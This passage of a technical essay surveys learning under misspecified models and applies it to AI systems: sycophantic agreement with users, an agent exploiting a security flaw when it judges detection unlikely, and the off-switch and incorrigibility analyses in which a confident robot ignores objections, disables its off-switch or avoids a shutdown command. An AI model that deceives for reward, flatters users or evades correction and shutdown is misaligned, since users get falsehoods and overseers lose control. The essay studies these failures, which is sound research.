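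A better list of hypotheses solves the assistant's problem. Suppose a third hypothesis, H3, predicts 60% satisfaction with brief reports and 70% with detailed ones. Each detailed report favours H3 over H2 by 0.42 nats on average. After 50 reports, the odds in favour of H3 grow by a factor of more than a billion, enough to overcome a prior probability of one in a million. H3 doesn't need to be very accurate. Lowering H1's prediction from 99% to 97% would also be enough, because H1 would then be closer to the truth than H2.

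After switching to brief reports, the assistant can add H3 only if it kept the earlier reactions or their counts, because brief reports provide no evidence for H3 over H2.

### When the agent's actions determine what is closest

When the agent chooses its actions, the closest hypothesis depends on which actions it takes. If $\sigma(a)$ is the share of the time that the agent takes action $a$, its data favour the hypothesis with the smallest weighted KL divergence, as they did among particles:

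$$K(\sigma, H) = \sum_a \sigma(a)\,\mathrm{KL}_a(H).$$

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, used this weighted divergence to define the states in which such an agent can come to rest. A strategy $\sigma$ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief $\mu$ over the hypotheses such that:

- every action that the agent takes under $\sigma$ has the highest expected reward under $\mu$;
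- $\mu$ gives positive probability only to hypotheses that minimise $K(\sigma, \cdot)$.

The assistant is in equilibrium if it believes H2 and always writes brief reports. Always writing detailed reports is not an equilibrium, because the resulting data favour H2, and an assistant that believes H2 would switch to brief reports. With particles A and B from the last section, there are two equilibria, one for each format. With C and D, the only equilibrium is a mixture with 73% detailed reports, which is also the share Thompson sampling converged to.

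When the truth is among the hypotheses, the second condition amounts to closed-loop identification, and economists call the corresponding state a self-confirming equilibrium. Under misspecification, where none of the hypotheses is true, the agent's predictions may be wrong even for actions it takes all the time.

One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples shows why varied data may not help. An instructor praises or criticises a student's first performance and then watches a second one. The two performances are independent, but the instructor attributes any systematic change to the feedback. Students usually improve after a poor performance and get worse after a good one, so criticism seems to help and praise seems to harm. If performances have a standard deviation of 1 and the instructor loses $1.81s$ in reputation for criticising one that is $s$ above average, then in equilibrium the instructor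 criticises 84% of performances, although criticising only the below-average half would be best. The instructor never discovers the mistake, despite regularly seeing what follows both praise and criticism.

A wrong model can also be harmless if its errors don't affect the decision, as with the machine whose controller needed only the ratio of two unknowns. In another example, a worker chooses how hard to work under a tax that rises faster than income. If she assumes the tax is proportional to income, she mistakes her average tax rate for her marginal rate (the rate on an additional dollar). When the tax grows with the square of income, her average rate is half her marginal rate, so she works too much. If she instead fits a straight line with an intercept, and her income is normally distributed, the line's slope equals her expected marginal rate. She then works exactly the right amount, even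 though her model of the tax schedule is still wrong.

### Agents that never settle

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of a myopic Bayesian agent settles, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The proof adds small random disturbances to the rewards so that behaviour changes smoothly with beliefs. The theorem doesn't show that behaviour will settle.

Their example of a seller shows how it may not. The seller can charge \$2, which sells 34 units on average for revenue of \$68, or \$10, which sells 2 units for revenue of \$20. The seller assumes that average sales are $a - bp$ at price $p$, with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5. Fitting both averages requires $a = 42$ and $b = 4$, which the seller considers impossible. If the seller always charges \$2, the best fit is $a = 40$ and $b = 3$, which predicts revenue of \$100 at a price of \$10. The seller therefore tries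 \$10 and sells only 2 units on average. If the seller keeps charging \$10, the models that fit best predict much higher revenue at \$2, so the seller returns to \$2.

The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the seller charges \$2 in 35 periods out of 36 and loses about 2% of revenue on average. Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, had already shown that no single price can be a steady state in a special case of this problem.

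Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) show in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* that only uniform Berk-Nash equilibria can be long-run outcomes. Roughly, an equilibrium is uniform if its action remains optimal even when the agent's confidence swings between equally close hypotheses, as it does in the coin example. If the action is the only optimal one under every such belief, the equilibrium is uniformly strict. For any probability below one, there are initial beliefs from which the agent reaches a given uniformly strict equilibrium with at least that probability. If the agent believes that its actions don't affect the outcomes, it has a positive probability of reaching every uniformly strict equilibrium from any initial belief, so the final outcome can depend on early luck.

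Convergence is not guaranteed in general. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove it for a class of problems in which a single number can summarise the agent's beliefs. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, note that earlier work either assumed that actions converge or proved that they do in specific applications. They instead study how often the agent takes each action, because these frequencies can converge even if the actions keep changing.

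### A theory of sycophancy

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to language models to explain why they may continue to agree with users who are wrong (sycophancy), state falsehoods confidently, or deceive people. In its model of sycophancy, an agent chooses between agreeing with a user's false claim and correcting it. The user approves of agreement with probability $p_S$ and of an honest correction with probability $p_H$. The agent tries to maximise approval, but it has only one parameter, $\theta$, and assumes that these probabilities are $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, so it cannot represent a user who usually approves of both.

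If the agent agrees a share $\pi$ of the time, the closest value of $\theta$ is

$$\theta^* = \pi\,p_S + (1-\pi)(1-p_H).$$

The agent agrees if $\theta^*$ is above one half and is honest if it is below. Four main regions follow:

| Approval of agreement | Approval of honesty | Agent with one parameter | Agent that knows both rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Above 50% | Honest | Honest |
| Above 50% | Below 50% | Agrees | Agrees |
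| Above 50% | Above 50% | Either can last | Whichever gets more approval |
| Below 50% | Below 50% | Alternates | Whichever gets more approval |

Suppose the user approves of 60% of agreeing responses and 90% of honest ones, but the agent's model assumes the two rates sum to 100%. An agent that always agrees estimates $\theta$ at 0.6, predicts only 40% approval for honesty, and continues to agree. If it is honest 10% of the time, the best fit $\theta^*$ is 0.55, which still favours agreeing. It would have to be honest more than 20% of the time before the best fit favoured honesty. If both approval rates are below 50%, whichever response the agent gives makes the other look better. The agent is guaranteed to settle on honesty only if the user approves of more than half of honest responses and less than half of agreeing ones, which is true of a quarter of all possible pairs of rates. An agent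 that knew both rates would be honest for half of all pairs.

Xu and colleagues obtain the same results for false statements by replacing agreement with fluent falsehoods and honesty with accurate answers. Their model of deception is different. The agent can exploit a security weakness, which earns 100 points if it succeeds and loses 100 if the agent is caught, or report the weakness for a certain 10 points. Exploiting pays if the probability of being caught is below

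$$\frac{100 - 10}{100 - (-100)} = 0.45.$$

The agent considers only risks within a fixed range. If the whole range lies below 0.45, it exploits forever, even if it is caught every time. If the whole range lies above 0.45, it always reports. If the range includes values on both sides and the real risk is above 0.45, reporting is an equilibrium. But an agent that only reports gets no evidence about the risk, so its beliefs can still be optimistic enough to justify trying to exploit.

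### What the experiments test

Xu and colleagues tested both models on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano, all from 2025 or earlier. They report more than 30,000 trials and 1.5 million interactions. They included the agent's last ten actions and their results in each prompt, but did not train the language models during the experiments.

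In the sycophancy experiment, a simulated user made false claims, such as that the earth is flat, and the agent chose whether to agree with the user or correct them. Xu and colleagues prompted the agent to maximise user satisfaction and to look at what had earned rewards so far. They tested 100 combinations of approval rates, running each ten times for 50 steps, and measured the agent's behaviour over the last ten steps.

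The results broadly matched the predicted regions. When only honesty earned high approval, the median rate of agreement was near zero for all six models. The models agreed almost all the time when only agreement earned high approval. When both earned high approval, runs differed widely, and some agents kept agreeing even though honesty was also an option. Agents switched most often when both earned low approval.

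This pattern is weaker evidence for the one-parameter model than it seems. The comparison agent in the theory already knows both approval rates, whereas a real agent has to learn them. A greedy agent could keep a separate estimate for each response, both starting at 50%, and remember only the last ten steps. If agreement earns 60% approval, this agent usually has no reason to try honesty. If both rates are low, it abandons one response, then the other, and returns to the first once it has forgotten the bad results. It would produce much the same four regions, although its model can represent the truth. The experiment therefore can't separate misspecification from short memory and a lack of exploration. A more direct test would show a model only the approval rates for honest answers and ask it to predict approval for agreement. Under the one-parameter model, predicted approval for agreement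 must fall as approval for honesty rises.

The deception experiment provides even less evidence about learning. Xu and colleagues varied the real risk of being caught from 0 to 100% in 11 steps and gave each model three different prompts. The first told the agent that the risk was below 10% and that it rarely changed this belief, even after failures. This overconfident agent exploited nearly every time, even when it was certain to be caught. The second prompt set the risk above 90% and made safety the highest priority, and this pessimistic agent almost never exploited, even when there was no risk. The experiment shows that the models follow such instructions despite contrary evidence, but not that training gives a model beliefs with such limits.

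The third agent had to estimate the risk from its own record, but keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. It exploited less as the real risk rose, but often did not stop completely when that risk was above the 45% threshold. This could be because optimistic beliefs persisted, as the theory allows, or because the models followed the estimation rule imperfectly. The published choices don't distinguish between the two.

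Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should restrict what an agent can believe, for instance with a risk-assessment module whose estimates never fall below a fixed minimum. This would deliberately lock the agent into pessimism, so it would never learn that an action is safe. The right minimum also depends on the rewards. If a successful exploit earned 1,000 points instead of 100, the threshold for preventing deception would rise from 0.45 to 0.90, so a minimum of 0.5 would no longer be enough.

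### Making the posterior less confident

A tempered posterior gives each observation less influence by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$P_\eta(H \mid \text{data}) \propto w(H)\,L_t(H)^{\eta}.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the average lead of H2 after 50 detailed reports falls from 8.3 to 0.83 nats. The odds are then 2.3 to 1 instead of 4,000 to 1, so an assistant that uses Thompson sampling would still try detailed reports often. But tempering does not change which hypothesis is closest, so after 500 detailed reports the odds are back at 4,000 to 1.

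Tempering does help when the closest hypothesis is a good one and the ordinary posterior fails to find it in reasonable time. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) studies regressions that assume equal noise in all observations, although some observations have none. Standard Bayesian inference gave too much weight to needlessly complex models and predicted badly, even though the closest model on the list was a simple one. A smaller $\eta$ corrected this, and the paper proposes choosing $\eta$ by how well the tempered posterior predicts each new observation from the earlier ones.

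The assistant would do better if it measured closeness to the truth by squared error. H1's prediction is off by 24 percentage points and H2's by 45, so an assistant that weighted hypotheses by their squared errors would favor H1 and write detailed reports. But this depends on the numbers. If the user liked 62% of detailed reports, H2 would be closer by squared error too, even though detailed reports would still be slightly better.

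### Checking the fit and widening the list

Posterior odds compare the hypotheses only with one another, so they can strongly favor a bad hypothesis over a worse one. A test of fit checks whether any hypothesis explains the data acceptably. Suppose that the user dislikes 5 of 20 detailed reports. The probability of 5 or more dislikes is less than one in 500,000 under H1, and the probability of 5 or fewer is less than one in 20,000 under H2. The assistant can reject both and replace its list with, say, 100 evenly spaced satisfaction rates for detailed reports. Spreading the prior over 100 rates lowers the log prior probability of the best one by about 4.6 nats. When the competitor is H2, the evidence from about 11 detailed reports offsets this on average.

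A test can only detect errors that affect the data the agent collects. If the assistant switches to brief reports after a single disliked detailed one, both hypotheses fit all later reactions perfectly and the test never detects a problem. It also finds nothing wrong with the agent that always agrees with its user, because that agent predicts 60% approval and gets 60%. Exploration alone made the assistant confidently wrong, but combining it with a test would reveal that both hypotheses are wrong.

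### Hedging

An agent may also suspect that its list is incomplete without knowing what is missing. Esponda and Pouzo refer to Lanzani (2025) for decision rules for such agents. A standard version from robust control values an action under hypothesis $H$ by

$$\min_{q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[\text{reward}] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid a, H)\big)\Big\}.$$

The agent imagines a worse distribution $q$ than the one its hypothesis predicts, and $\lambda$ determines how strongly it discounts distributions far from that prediction. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the agent more cautious. In Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, the agent becomes more cautious when its models explain past data badly and less cautious when they explain it well. These changes in caution can themselves make its behaviour cycle.

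Hedging can limit the damage from relying too heavily on a wrong model, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence. In the assistant's problem, a higher probability of satisfaction always means a higher hedged value, so an assistant that is certain of H2 still chooses brief reports for any $\lambda$. If the assistant's caution depended on how well its model fit the data, that caution would also fade as brief reports accumulated, because H2 predicts their results correctly.

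## Can an agent lock into a wrong model of what people want?

So far, the assistant has seen directly whether the user was satisfied. But often an agent sees only what people do, such as which report they ask for or when they intervene, and has to infer what they want. To do this, it needs a model of how preferences lead to behaviour, and that model can be wrong too. An agent that is sure of a person's preferences also has little reason to keep listening to that person.

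### Assistance games

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues introduced assistance games in 2016, under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a prior over $\theta$. When the person takes action $a$ in state $s$, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule. The likelihood is $\pi^H(a \mid s, \theta)$, the robot's model of how a person with preferences $\theta$ behaves. Most work assumes Boltzmann rationality, which makes better actions exponentially more likely:

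$$\pi^H(a \mid s,\theta) \propto e^{\beta\, Q(s,a;\theta)},$$

where $Q$ is the value of the action to the person. At $\beta = 0$ the person acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person almost always takes the best action.

A robot that plays this game well acts partly to learn $\theta$, for instance by asking before it does something irreversible. Greedy preference tuning doesn't plan actions for what they could teach the robot. Planning them exactly usually takes too much computation, because the robot has to consider how its belief about $\theta$ could change at every future step.

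### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value $U$ to a person. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, which has a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

A perfectly rational person allows the action only if $U$ is positive, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. Compared with the better of the other two options, the robot gains

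$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0) \ge 0.$$

The gain comes from cases in which the person stops a harmful action or permits a useful one that the robot would have dropped. As the robot becomes more certain, it expects fewer such cases. If its belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean 1, the gain shrinks quickly:

| Standard deviation of the belief | Probability that the action is harmful | Gain from waiting |
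|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.0000018 |

A robot with a point estimate gains nothing by waiting, even if the person never makes a mistake. If the person is fallible, waiting makes it worse off. Suppose that the action is worth either 1 or −1, that the robot gives −1 a probability $p$ below one half, and that the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$. Waiting is then worth $1-p-e$ and acting $1-2p$, so

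$$\Delta = p - e.$$

The robot waits only if it thinks that it is more likely to be wrong than the person is. With an error rate of 5%, it waits at $p = 12.5\%$ but not at 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar formula for normal beliefs with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi}{dU}\right] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows the action, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and the person's decision depends strongly on $U$. The second is the robot's expected loss if someone would overrule it equally often but at random. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) gives a version in which the person communicates a preference to the robot. If the person has limited rationality, the robot keeps its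 off-switch only if it is uncertain.

If the robot plays this game repeatedly and has no other source of information, overruling the person can cause lock-in. A robot that never waits never hears an objection, so its belief doesn't change, just as the assistant's belief doesn't change while it writes only brief reports. A robot that uses a point estimate is especially prone to lock-in because the point estimate corresponds to $p = 0$ from the start.

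Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched that of the correct posterior. A more uncertain robot deferred more but proposed worse actions, and the loss grew with the number of actions available.

### After the robot has learned enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky has called a related difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. The robot accepts correction because it can learn about $\theta$ from the person's reaction. As it learns more from any source, it has less to learn from that reaction. Once it has used all the available evidence, it maximises expected value under its final posterior and treats further objections as mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off-switch, learn what it needs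 from those sources, and then decide.

One reply is that such a robot should overrule people if its posterior is right. With $p = 2\%$ and $e = 5\%$, the person is worse off when the robot waits. Confident mistakes are also rare under realizability, because an exact posterior seldom gives the truth a very low probability.

This reply fails if the true preferences are not among the hypotheses. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a robot may have a programming error. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the person, or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one robot out of ten, the error reverses a sign, so the robot calculates $2 + 52\theta$ for the risky action and prefers it whatever it believes about $\theta$. If $\theta = 1$, the person loses 50. This happens 5% of the time, so the expected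 loss is 2.5, which is more than the person can hope to gain in the other cases.

An off-switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because every hypothesis it considers contains the same error. The robot can be very uncertain about $\theta$ and still see no reason to shut down, since uncertainty protects the person only if it includes the possibility of that error.

Another reply is to give the robot a much wider prior, so that it considers almost every possible set of preferences. Carey objects that exact inference over all of them is intractable, and that any approximation would have to be free of serious errors. The robot could also assume that preferences change. Suppose it is certain today but believes that the user's preferences reverse with probability 1% before each report. After six reports without feedback, it gives a 5.7% probability to being wrong, so it again prefers to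 ask a person who is wrong 5% of the time. This keeps the robot listening indefinitely, but it wouldn't correct the reversed sign.

Carey himself suggests a shutdown command that works regardless of the robot's beliefs. In his example, the person can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an average value of 0.9. This protection disappears if the robot can avoid the place where the command works. If the robot gets as much reward for shutting down as it expects from continuing, it is indifferent between the two once it is there, but it will still avoid the place if a detour has even the slightest benefit.

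### Behaviour that fits several preferences

An agent may be unable to identify a user's true preferences even when they are among the hypotheses it considers. Suppose the user asks for a brief report every time. The user may prefer brief reports and choose well, may prefer detailed ones and always choose badly, or may not care and choose out of habit. All three explanations predict the same requests, so seeing more requests never changes their relative probabilities.

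In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some decision procedure would produce that behaviour from that reward. Preferring simple explanations doesn't single out the right reward function, since absurd combinations of reward and decision procedure can be almost as simple as the simplest explanation available. They conclude that the agent needs assumptions about how people's choices relate to their preferences, and that it cannot learn these from behaviour.

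Boltzmann rationality is such an assumption. It rules out a person who always chooses badly, but it doesn't determine how strong a person's preferences are. If a user chooses detailed reports 80% of the time, then $\beta$ times the difference in value equals $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The difference could be 1.39 with $\beta = 1$, or 0.139 with $\beta = 10$. If a detailed report costs 0.5 more to produce, in the same units, it is worth the extra cost only if $\beta = 1$. The assistant can distinguish these two cases by offering a discount worth 0.5 on brief reports. The user would still choose detailed ones 71% of the time if $\beta = 1$, but only 2.6% of the time if $\beta = 10$.

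Sometimes a person's action is ambiguous even though the robot's model of people is correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Structure A requires the next block at the side. Structure B still needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. A person who wants A therefore always places the block at the side, and a person who wants B does so half the time. If the robot initially gives A a probability $b$, then after seeing a block at the side it gives A the probability

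$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

For $b = 0.3$ this is only 46%, so the robot finishes structure B. A block on top would also lead it to build B. Whenever $b$ is below one third, a person who wants A cannot get it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot treat actions as deliberate signals. A person who wants B can make that clear by placing the block on top, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean A. They prove that in a certain class of assistance games, one round of this reasoning leads to an optimal strategy for both players. But if people don't signal, the robot misreads half of those who want B. With $b = 0.3$, it then builds the wrong structure in 35% of cases, compared with 30% for the robot that takes actions literally. People can learn to signal to the first robot, however, whereas nothing they do will change the literal robot's conclusion.

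### Wrong models of people

*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how such errors affect obedience. A person gives orders, and the robot infers the person's preferences from them before deciding whether to obey. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's posterior is correct, the robot can serve the person better by disobeying some orders. But if the robot's model leaves out features that the person cares about, it may disobey good orders. Extra features are less dangerous, since they tend to make the robot more obedient.

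The robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. Suppose the assistant believes that the user chose among a brief report, a detailed report and no report, but a fault in the menu hides the detailed option. The assistant compares two hypotheses. Under the true one, the user values detailed reports at 1 and brief ones at 0.5. The wrong one swaps these values, and no report is worth 0 under both. With $\beta = 2$, the user picks the brief report 73% of the time, and each such choice multiplies the odds of the wrong hypothesis by 2.7. Choosing no report leaves the odds unchanged. After ten choices, the odds are typically about 1,500 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis.

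*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) classifies such errors. Some do no harm on average, while others lead the robot to believe the opposite of the truth.

A tiny error in an agent's model of how a person behaves can make its estimate of what that person wants badly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study agents that infer the single most likely reward parameter from demonstrations. They prove that when actions are continuous, for any assumed model and any data set, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in KL divergence but whose true parameter is far from the estimate. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two parameters.

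In their illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and higher numbers normally suggest a higher $\theta$. The person follows the assumed model except when $\theta$ is below 0.001. Numbers in a window $10^{-12}$ wide around 0.99 are then a billion times more likely than the model predicts. The person still picks from this window less than once in a thousand choices, and the divergence is only about 0.01 nats. But if the one observed choice falls in the window, the correct model implies a $\theta$ near 0, while the assumed model implies a high one.

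This construction places the error exactly where the data happen to lie, and Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice. They also prove a reassuring result. It requires the log-probability of each action to be strongly concave in the reward parameter. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as the parameter rises can't become attractive again later. The expected squared error then satisfies

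$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the estimate, $\theta^*$ the truth, $\tilde\pi$ the assumed behaviour and $\pi^*$ the real one. The constant $c$ measures the curvature. With $c = 1$ and a divergence of 0.02 nats, the expected squared error is at most 0.04.

The bound assumes that a unique reward explains the data, so it sets aside the problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann. It also assumes concavity, which can fail in simple navigation tasks. In the experiments, however, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. The simulated people were short-sighted or underestimated the randomness of three grid worlds, where a move went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The experiments also used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft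 on a pad, and the unknown reward parameter was the pad's position.

They also trained a model to imitate ten real players, who often crashed because they didn't allow enough for gravity. They then mixed this imitation with near-optimal play in varying proportions and used each mixture as the assumed model of the players. The inferred reward improved as the share of imitation rose. But the mixtures differ from the imitation only in being too rational. A researcher who corrects one bias and introduces another might not see the same steady improvement.

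### Consistent answers, wrong preferences

A standard Bayesian update can settle on the wrong preferences even when the person never makes a mistake. Oh, Lee and Ok (2024) prove this with a small example in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*. Suppose a user gives humour a weight of 0.1 and helpfulness a weight of 0.9. The assistant repeatedly shows the user two responses and asks which is better. In most pairs, the responses are equally helpful but one is funnier by one point, so the user picks the funnier one. In another kind of pair, one response is four points less funny but one point more helpful. The user picks that response because $-4 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.9 = 0.5$ is positive.

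The assistant assumes $\beta = 1$, which means it expects the user to be rather unreliable. It would expect the user to choose the funnier response in an easy pair 52% of the time under the true weights, and 73% of the time if only humour mattered. The user chooses it every time, so each easy question favours the humour-only hypothesis by 0.33 nats. Each question about a hard pair favours the true weights by 3.5 nats. But there are 19 easy questions for every hard one, so their combined evidence outweighs that of the hard questions, and the estimate converges to a weight of 1 on humour and 0 on helpfulness.

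The assistant chooses its questions at random, so more exploration wouldn't help. A full posterior over the weights would make the same mistake, since by Berk's theorem it concentrates on the closest hypothesis. The mistake comes from fixing $\beta$, which makes the assistant interpret reliable answers as strong preferences. If it estimated $\beta$ as well, it would find that a reliable user with a small weight on humour explains every answer.

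Oh and colleagues repair the update by ignoring intensity. If a set of weights predicts the user's answer, they multiply its probability by $1-\gamma$, and otherwise by $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a small positive number that allows for mistakes. Every set with some weight on humour predicts the answers to the easy questions, so those answers no longer distort the result. The answer to the hard question favours weights on humour below 0.2, but the assistant can't tell which weight in that range is correct. Oh and colleagues give the expected error in this example as zero, but an estimate drawn uniformly from the range has an average error of about 0.07. The error of the standard update is 1.27.

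The assistant needs more varied questions to locate the weights more precisely. The full method picks questions for which it considers both answers about equally likely, so each answer makes roughly half of the remaining possibilities less plausible. The method provably converges to within the precision that the available questions allow, if $\gamma$ is larger than the user's highest error rate on any question. In a test with simulated, perfectly reliable users of a conversational assistant, it mispredicted 0.2% of choices after 100 questions, compared with 6.1% for the standard update with random questions. The simulated users had fixed weights and followed the assumed feedback model, but real users may not.

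### People who are still learning

People may also be learning what they want. A user who has never received a detailed report may ask for brief reports only because brief reports are familiar. An assistant that treats each request as an informed choice would then copy the user's lock-in.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study this situation in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. The person tries options and sees the rewards, while the robot sees only which options the person tries. They find that people who choose better on their own aren't always easier to help. A person who stays with an option after a success and switches after a failure wastes many choices, but reveals every outcome to the robot. The robot can combine these outcomes and choose better than the person would.

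*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) examines what a robot can infer about a person's preferences only by watching them. The paper first assumes that the person's average regret goes to zero. The robot can then learn which action is best by copying the person's last action. If rewards are between 0 and 1, its total regret is at most one more than the person's. But it may never learn how much better that action is. For example, a person who always chooses detailed reports might value them at 1 and brief ones at 0, or value both at 0.5. Watching for longer doesn't show which is true, so in the worst case the robot's error in estimating these values is at least 0.35 at every step.

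The robot can infer more from a person who keeps making informative mistakes. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with a known $\beta$, and their estimates of the rewards improve over time, the robot can infer differences in value from how often they choose each action. For example, if $\beta = 2$ and the person chooses detailed reports 80% of the time, the difference in value is $\ln 4 / 2 \approx 0.69$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method goes to zero if every action keeps a reasonable share of the choices. The method works less well for actions the person rarely takes, because the estimate depends on the logarithm of a small and uncertain frequency.

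### Signs that no hypothesis fits

A robot can check its model before relying on it. Milli and colleagues propose that the robot obey every order for a fixed number of steps, then test how well its model predicts those orders, and keep obeying if the predictions are poor. Carey points out that a check aimed at some kinds of error leaves the robot exposed to others.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) developed a continuous version in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. The robot estimates $\beta$ together with the preferences. If the person looks irrational under every hypothesis, the estimate of $\beta$ is low, and the robot infers that its list of hypotheses may lack something the person cares about. It then learns little from the person's actions instead of fitting them to the nearest hypothesis. The researchers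 showed this on a seven-joint robot arm that learned from demonstrations and from people pushing it during a task.

Suppose the user cares only about charts, but the assistant considers only length. If half of the detailed reports and half of the brief ones contain charts, the user's choices appear random with respect to length. The assistant then estimates a $\beta$ near zero, which gives it reason to suspect that it is missing something, although a user who chooses carelessly would produce the same pattern. If every detailed report contains charts and no brief one does, the user appears to prefer detail and to choose perfectly rationally. The assistant discovers its mistake only if it varies length and charts separately.

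### When the agent influences the answers

The methods above treat people's behaviour as evidence independent of the agent. But people who consult an assistant may adopt its opinions, and developers may then train the next version on what those people say. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models this loop with one language model and $N-1$ users, who all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. At every step, the users receive new, accurate but noisy measurements and combine them with the model's latest estimate. The model in turn combines all the users' estimates.

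Each participant attaches a precision, the inverse of the variance, to its estimate. The language model multiplies the users' precision by a trust factor $\lambda_1$, and the users multiply the model's by $\lambda_2$. Everyone applies Bayes' rule, but treats the others' estimates as independent evidence. In fact, a user's opinion comes back from the model as apparent confirmation. After one trip around the loop, old evidence has a weight of

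$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

times what it had before. Below 1, these echoes fade and new measurements eventually correct the group. Above 1, old evidence gains weight exponentially while new evidence accumulates only steadily, so the noise in the first few measurements determines the final belief. Qiu and colleagues state the theorem for the users' private averages, but those always converge to the truth. The argument and the simulations concern the beliefs that combine private data with what others report.

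With 100 users, the threshold is a trust factor of 0.1 each. At 0.11, each trip multiplies the weight of old evidence by 1.21, so after fifty trips the earliest evidence counts nearly 14,000 times. The group becomes more and more certain of a wrong value, even though its members keep collecting data that contradict it. Unlike the assistant stuck on brief reports, these users have enough evidence but give it almost no weight.

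If users trust the model at 0.5, the model would have to give their reports a weight below 0.02 to stay under the threshold. Subtracting the model's own earlier contribution from each report would work better, but that would require knowing how much the model had influenced that user. Trust may also fall as groups grow, as Qiu and colleagues note, so a large number of users doesn't by itself imply lock-in.

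They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano that held opinions on four topics from an online debating forum. Another copy played the authority, which read all the opinions and sent the agents a summary. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. In one case, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds. But the simulation doesn't show that the agents converged on a falsehood, because they received no new evidence, their instructions set how much they trusted the authority, and the topics were mostly matters of judgement.

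Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. The diversity of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages fell over time for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards all three times a new version replaced an old one. When they followed the most active users individually and controlled for other differences, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

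Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because other changes over time could have affected what people wrote. Less varied messages also don't mean that users hold false beliefs, and the data can't show whether their opinions changed. A randomised experiment could separate the model's influence from other causes by altering the responses that some users receive.

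## Can an agent escape a wrong model without dangerous experiments?

Most remedies for lock-in make the agent try an action that looks bad. This does little harm when the worst result is a disliked report, but some mistakes are permanent. Suppose the assistant gives a 34% probability to permanent punishment for a detailed report and 66% to H1. A planner with these beliefs never risks writing a detailed report, so it never finds out whether it was wrong. An assistant that uses Thompson sampling soon writes one, and from then on it gains 0.3 satisfied reactions per report if H1 is true, but loses 0.6 per report forever if the fear was justified.

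An agent can avoid this dilemma if someone who knows which actions are safe does the experimenting, but the agent then learns only what that person's behaviour reveals.

### Agents that try everything

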